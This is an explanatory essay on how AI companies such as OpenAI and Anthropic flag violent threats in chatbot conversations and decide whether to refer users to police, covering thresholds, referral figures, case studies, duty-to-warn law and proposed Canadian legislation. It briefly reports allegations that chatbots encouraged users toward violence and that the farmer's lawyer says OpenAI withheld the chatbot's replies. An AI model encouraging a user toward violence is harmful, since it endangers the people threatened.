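A company could test its detector for unequal treatment without waiting for attacks. It could run the detector on pairs of conversations that differ only in the user's apparent age, dialect or diagnosis, and count how often the detector flags each version. Outside researchers could do the same if the company gave them access.

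## When companies tell the police

Once a reviewer agrees that a user may be dangerous, the company has to decide whether to make a referral, which means giving the police information about the user before they ask for it. No American or Canadian law requires a referral for threats of violence, so each company sets its own threshold.

### From a flag to a referral

Suppose a man has written to ChatGPT for weeks about a former manager, and one night he writes that she deserves to be shot. Under the process OpenAI described in April 2026, automated systems scan conversations with tools ranging from simple blocklists to models that reason about what a user means. If they flag his message, a trained reviewer reads it with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, decide that the man has broken the rules, or pass the case on for closer study.

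OpenAI can close the account of a user who breaks its rules. It may then close any other accounts they have and try to stop the user from opening new ones, though the user can appeal. If a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, investigators assess the risk using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others.

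A ban and a referral are therefore separate decisions, and OpenAI does not tell the police about most of its bans for violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's messages before the company decided to ban the attacker without telling the police, according to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*, an article for a Minnesota law journal.

OpenAI has treated people who threaten only themselves differently. In an August 2025 policy summary quoted by Mother Jones, the company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. That policy makes sense for nearly everyone who talks about suicide. But most mass shooters are suicidal too, and one of them might write at length about wanting to die and say very little about killing others. If a reviewer classed his case as self-harm, nobody would consider referring him to the police.

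### The "credible and imminent" threshold

OpenAI did not refer the attacker's account in 2025 because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". That standard works well for declared plans. If a man writes that he will shoot his manager on Friday with his brother's gun, a reviewer can see a target, a weapon and a date. Another man might spend five months describing his humiliation and comparing himself to past killers, then mention a gun at home. He gives no date, perhaps because he hasn't chosen one, but he could still be more dangerous than the first man, who may only be venting.

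The Secret Service's study showed that few attackers announce they are about to act. A company that waited for such an announcement before telling the police would miss most attackers or learn of them too late.

The emphasis on urgency also has a legal basis. The US Stored Communications Act generally forbids companies that carry people's messages from giving customers' data to the government, but it makes an exception when a company believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure "without delay". Van Dort considers OpenAI's policy consistent with this exception. The exception might not cover a company that reported every slowly growing grievance.

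O'Leary told the Canadian government in February 2026 that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a user might never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. A reviewer can now refer someone who mentions none of these, but the risk must still be imminent and credible. The second man might qualify because of his gun and his interest in past killers. Judging whether an attack is imminent is still hard when the person has given no hint of a date, so the decision depends heavily on the reviewer.

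OpenAI's assurance that it would now refer the June 2025 account is easy to give after an attack. A better test of the new criteria would be to count how many of the other accounts banned for violence that month would also qualify for referral. A few dozen would be a small burden, but thousands would mean sending the police to a great many harmless people.

The same exercise could find people who are still dangerous. O'Leary dates the changes only to "the past several months", so some may have come before the attack in February. Whenever a company relaxes its criteria, it could review the accounts it has banned, since staff have already read those conversations and the list is fairly short. O'Leary doesn't mention such a review. She did promise direct contacts with the Canadian police and periodic checks on the thresholds of OpenAI's automated systems. Those checks matter because reviewers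 see only what the systems flag.

### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or roughly one for every six million of its 1.2 billion weekly users. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) lists what the announcement left out, including the countries involved, the number of arrests and the totals for earlier quarters. Without those earlier totals, outsiders can't tell whether the revised criteria led to more referrals.

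The table sets the referrals beside the figures in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, a page that gives no count of violence referrals.

| What OpenAI counted | Period in 2026 | Number | Who starts the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-safety reports | January–June | 126,597 | OpenAI, under a legal duty |
| Government requests for account data without content | January–June | 620 | A government |
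| Government requests for content | January–June | 146 | A government |
| Emergency requests | January–June | 28 | A government |
| Violence referrals | July–September | Over 200 | OpenAI, by choice |

OpenAI sends about 300 times as many child-safety reports as violence referrals each quarter. This may be partly because the law requires companies to report child abuse material. Another possible reason is that software can match an image against known abuse material, while a person has to interpret a threat.

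OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other about a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI about the farmer, and the FBI told Brazil's justice ministry. He was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He must have been arrested around 20 June, so the referral came before the quarter that OpenAI was reporting on.

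The farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could matter a great deal because they might show that he was taking part in a story, or that the chatbot encouraged him. OpenAI would have reason not to publicize such encouragement.

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. Rijo points out that the company hasn't promised to include referrals by country or the number of banned accounts. Arrests alone would be a poor measure of success, because the police can arrest someone who never meant to act. Better measures would be how often the police found a weapon or a real plan, and whether anyone carried out an attack after OpenAI considered referring them but didn't.

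### Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's published rule is looser than OpenAI's. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's privacy policy lets it share data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. The danger doesn't have to be imminent. The policy permits sharing but doesn't require it, so Anthropic's staff may apply a stricter standard in practice.

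In the Florida case, a woman allegedly told Claude on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring system flagged the messages, and a human team reviewed them and contacted the police. By 30 September she faced a felony charge under a Florida law on written threats of mass shootings. According to the sheriff, she later said she used AI like a "diary".

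A threshold based on declared plans easily catches a case like this one, which involved a named target and a gun. Few people would want a company to ignore it. But if she thought of the chat as a diary, she may never have meant the sheriff's office to receive a threat. A referral can prevent violence without leading to a prosecution, and Peterson's warning that criminal charges may deepen a grievance applies here too.

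Police records show how Anthropic responds to threats against itself. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), which draws on reporting by the San Francisco Standard, describes at least nine reports that year of threats against the company's staff. Five of the threats came through Claude or customer support. In all five cases, Anthropic gave the police identifying details, such as names, phone numbers and billing addresses, even when its security staff doubted the threat.

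In June, an Oklahoma man who couldn't get a refund wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. An Anthropic employee found a history of violence in a background check and thought the threat was credible, though the company has no office in Oklahoma. The man said that Anthropic was right to report him and that he still uses Claude. In August, another user wrote that he had bought a rifle and had the chief executive "in his sights". He later said he had been joking. The employee who spoke to the police wasn't worried for his own safety but wanted a record of the incident.

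Keeping a record is a reasonable aim, since several minor reports about one person may reveal a pattern. But if someone was only making a bad joke, the police now have a record of it under his name.

A third case shows how little time an imminent threat allows. On 29 July, a user told Claude to call the emergency services because he was bringing explosives to Anthropic's headquarters that afternoon. Claude replied with a suicide helpline and the emergency number. Anthropic reported the message the next day, which would have been too late if the threat had been real. By then, its analyst didn't consider the threat credible, partly because no attack had happened.

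These records come from the police force nearest to Anthropic's headquarters, so it isn't surprising that they concern threats to the company. They can't show how often Anthropic reports threats to other people. Still, a company that is both the possible victim and the only witness has an obvious reason to report a threat more readily than it would if someone else were the target.

Boguslaw, a reporter who is highly critical of Anthropic, adds that the company cited its own policy in refusing to show the police the messages about the rifle. This left the police unable to check the accusation. He also describes how Anthropic tracks "persons of interest" over time, and quotes a job advertisement that lists activism among the threats to follow. Threat assessors recommend tracking a person's behaviour over time, but doing this to activists who have threatened nobody could put peaceful critics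 under suspicion.

It is harder to establish what Google, Meta and xAI do. The Gavalas lawsuit alleges that Google flagged the man's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content but never restricted it (Lior, 2026, *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*). If that is true, Google detected something but did too little about it, although "sensitive content" could mean many things besides violence. There is no allegation this specific about Meta or xAI, which makes Grok.

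### Other responses to a flag

The police are only one of the options, and a company can combine several.

| Response | What it could achieve | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Takes away the chatbot's help | He opens another account or uses another product |
| Police referral | Officers can visit him and look into weapons | They overreact, or find no crime and leave |
| Threat assessment team | Specialists combine the chats with what others know and follow the case | No team is available, or it acts too slowly |
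| Family or trusted contact | Someone close can talk to him and lock up guns | The contact may be the intended victim |
| Supportive conversation | He may calm down or agree to seek help | Nobody who could intervene knows |

It can matter whether a company bans a man before or after the police visit him. If the ban comes first, he may guess that somebody has noticed him and either hide his preparations or hurry, and the company can no longer see what he writes. If the company leaves the account open, the chatbot must not help him in the meantime.

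The company's main weakness is that it knows so little about the person, and a threat assessment team would correct that. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, notes that in Tumbler Ridge the police knew the attacker's history while OpenAI had only her chats. A team of mental health and law enforcement specialists could have combined the two.

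A team looking into the man who wrote that his manager deserved to be shot might learn from his former employer that he has twice waited in the car park. It could then warn the manager, ask a relative to store his gun and arrange treatment. If the team instead learned from his sister that he has started a new job and seems happier, it might only check on him a month later. An AI company can't make these inquiries itself, and a police officer who visits once may not either.

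Van Dort proposes a national version of this, in which companies would report serious threats to a tipline and experts would decide which ones to send to the police. That would take the hardest decisions away from companies. But the experts would still start with only the chats, so the tipline would work much better if it could pass cases to local teams. Nobody has tested such a system with chatbot users.

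School shooters often steal guns from relatives, so an alert that persuaded a parent to lock up a gun could prevent an attack. But the attackers in Tumbler Ridge and Connecticut killed their own mothers. OpenAI tells parents only what they need to support a teenager's safety and doesn't show them the conversations. A mother told only that her child was in distress might not realise that she was in danger herself.

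### Arguments over a lower threshold

The case for reporting more people is that some of them will kill. How many lives reporting saves depends on how carefully a company chooses whom to refer. Suppose the police stop half the attackers they hear about, and each attack would have killed five people. If the company passed on every automated flag in the previous section's invented example, about one in 1,300 of the people referred would be a future attacker, and the police would have to handle about 520 referrals to save one life. If it referred only those who remained after the second review, the police would save almost one life per referral.

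Some people would accept 520 unnecessary visits to save a life, but if the police killed somebody in one of those visits, the referrals would cause as many deaths as they prevented. Futurism reports that readers warned of this danger when OpenAI announced its policy, because armed officers may make a mental health crisis worse. The danger is greater with someone who wants the police to kill him. Futurism also asks how OpenAI would find a user's location and what would stop someone from typing threats in another person's name to send armed police to that person's home.

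False alarms also take up police time. CIGI argues that a legal duty would give companies a strong reason to report ambiguous conversations, leaving the police to collect the missing context. The former FBI agent Michael German told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces "lots of false alarms", and that the police have often responded badly to reports. People who knew the gunmen of 2018 and 2019 had warned officers before the attacks. A chat log from a stranger could be even easier to dismiss, especially if it arrived among thousands of others.

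A lower threshold could also make people less candid. Suppose 60 future attackers tell a chatbot about their plans, and the company recognises and reports half of them, or 30. It then lowers its threshold and reports three-quarters of those who disclose. If news of the change frightens 20 of the 60 into silence, the company reports three-quarters of the remaining 40, which is still 30, and sends the police to many more harmless people.

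The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many attackers would stop talking. The Tumbler Ridge attacker allegedly kept discussing mass murder after OpenAI had banned her, so some attackers probably wouldn't stop. People with unwanted violent thoughts may be easier to scare off, because they already worry that they are dangerous. Their silence wouldn't hide an attack, but they might lose the only place where they felt able to ask for help.

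Users who fear a referral can also download a model and run it privately on a suitable computer, where nobody monitors their conversations. Business accounts leave a similar gap in monitoring. Mother Jones reports that AI companies often sell business plans with a promise to look at clients' conversations only in exceptional circumstances, and that more than nine million people used ChatGPT through business plans.

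The best threshold therefore depends on the response. A company needs little evidence to offer a user a helpline, but much more to refer them to the police, such as a plausible threat to a particular person or place. An expert team could handle the cases in between, where someone seems to be getting worse but hasn't stated a plan. OpenAI has investigators for such cases, but they work for the company and can't talk to a user's school or family.

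### The duty to warn

The closest legal precedent comes from psychotherapy. In 1969, a patient at the University of California told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist told the campus police, who briefly detained the man and released him. Nobody warned her, and he killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. Most American states now recognise some version of this duty.

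Telling the police may not be enough. In this case, they heard about the danger and let the man go, and the victim never had a chance to protect herself.

Lior, a law professor, thinks a narrow duty of this kind should apply to AI companies because, like therapists, they may know of a danger that nobody else can see. American companies also have weaker duties of confidentiality than therapists, which makes disclosure easier to justify. But Lior acknowledges difficulties. Content reviewers aren't clinicians, and even clinicians predict violence poorly. Companies have hundreds of millions of users, while a therapist has dozens of patients. And many violent conversations name no victim.

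That last difficulty is especially serious for expressive attackers. While a man who hates his manager has an identifiable target, someone who wants to be famous for killing may not have chosen a place, so a rule copied from Tarasoff could miss him.

Lior would limit the duty to cases that an AI system has flagged and humans have reviewed. The Tumbler Ridge account met both conditions. But a company could then avoid the duty by reviewing fewer cases, and Lior warns that companies might monitor less to know less. American law gives some reason for optimism. Companies must report child abuse material once they know about it but don't have to search for it, and OpenAI still reports a great deal of it. Threats are harder to recognise, though, so companies might behave differently with them.

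### Proposals for new laws

Van Dort recommends the child abuse law as a model for reporting threats. That law fines the largest companies up to $850,000 for failing to report, and more for repeated violations. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act already requires large online platforms, such as those run by Meta and X, to inform the authorities promptly when they find content that suggests a serious threat to life. It is less clear whether a private conversation with a chatbot would count as content on such a platform.

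Canadian privacy law also allows disclosure in an emergency without requiring it. CIPPIC, a legal clinic at the University of Ottawa, objects that companies decide for themselves whether to report and face no enforceable consequences when they are wrong. *Danger was flagged, but not reported*, an opinion piece in Future of Good by a health ethics researcher, argues that OpenAI made a clinical kind of judgement it was never equipped to make.

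In June 2026 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which would require social media services and AI chatbots to address harm before it occurs (Government of Canada, 2026). The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) reports that the bill includes crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. Such a protocol could range from a helpline message to a call to the police, and one safety advocate said the bill's effectiveness would depend on the details. Chatbot operators would also have to publish safety plans that cover harmful behaviour as well as harmful content, according to the law news site Mondaq.

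The bill had not passed by early December. The minister responsible had just defended it before a parliamentary committee, where he mentioned Tumbler Ridge. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) expected changes to the bill. Opponents think it would go too far. Neilson, in *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, argues that Canadians would have to assume someone was monitoring their conversations, and that some companies might leave the country. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, also warns on his blog (2026) about making companies liable for reporting private conversations, and favours more transparency instead.

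Transparency would be useful under any of these laws. If companies published their reporting thresholds and the results of their referrals, legislators could see, before setting a rule, whether companies were reporting too many or too few people. Transparency would not help a victim whom a company had failed to protect.

On 3 December 2026, 21 state and local prosecutors in the United States wrote to at least ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and X. According to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), they asked the companies to have human reviewers read high-risk conversations about firearms and to refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams. They also asked that chatbots enter a crisis mode that a user can't cancel by saying it was role-play.

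The letter has no legal force. It usefully mentions crisis teams, which give companies an alternative to armed police. But its focus on guns would leave out the boy in Pirkkala, who used a knife. The prosecutors also complain that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police. OpenAI did say in its April statement that it notifies the police when a risk is imminent and credible, but the company wrote that rule and can change it.

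### How liability could change what companies report

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits could settle some of this before any legislature does. If the court rejects OpenAI's argument that it had no duty to warn the police, other companies will probably lower their thresholds for reporting users.

The law can act indirectly against an attacker who expects to die by putting pressure on the company that runs the chatbot he uses, because the company, unlike him, has money and a future to lose.

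Liability could also make companies report too much. Suppose a company expects to lose $50 million if it fails to report someone who then attacks, while each unnecessary referral costs it $5,000 in staff time and complaints. Assume for simplicity that a referral removes its liability. It saves money by reporting anyone whose chance of attacking is above

$5,000 ÷ $50,000,000 = 1 in 10,000

About one in 1,300 of the raw flags in the invented example was right, so this company would do best to send all 120,000 to the police without a second review. Its calculation leaves out the harm to innocent users and the cost of police time. If the company had to bear another $45,000 of that harm for each unnecessary referral, its threshold for referral would rise to one in 1,000, and it would have a reason to check the flags first.

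In other cases, liability can discourage reporting. If the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are right about why OpenAI didn't tell the police, the company feared being sued over its chatbot's replies more than being sued for not reporting. The Gavalas lawsuit uses Google's 38 flags as evidence against the company, which could lead other companies to keep fewer records.

A law could reduce these problems by holding companies accountable for how they decide what to report. It could protect a company whose trained reviewers assessed a case promptly and recorded their reasons, even if their decision turned out to be wrong, and penalise one that ignored its own flags or forwarded everything to the police. It could also require the company to give investigators both sides of the conversation, including any replies that might embarrass it.
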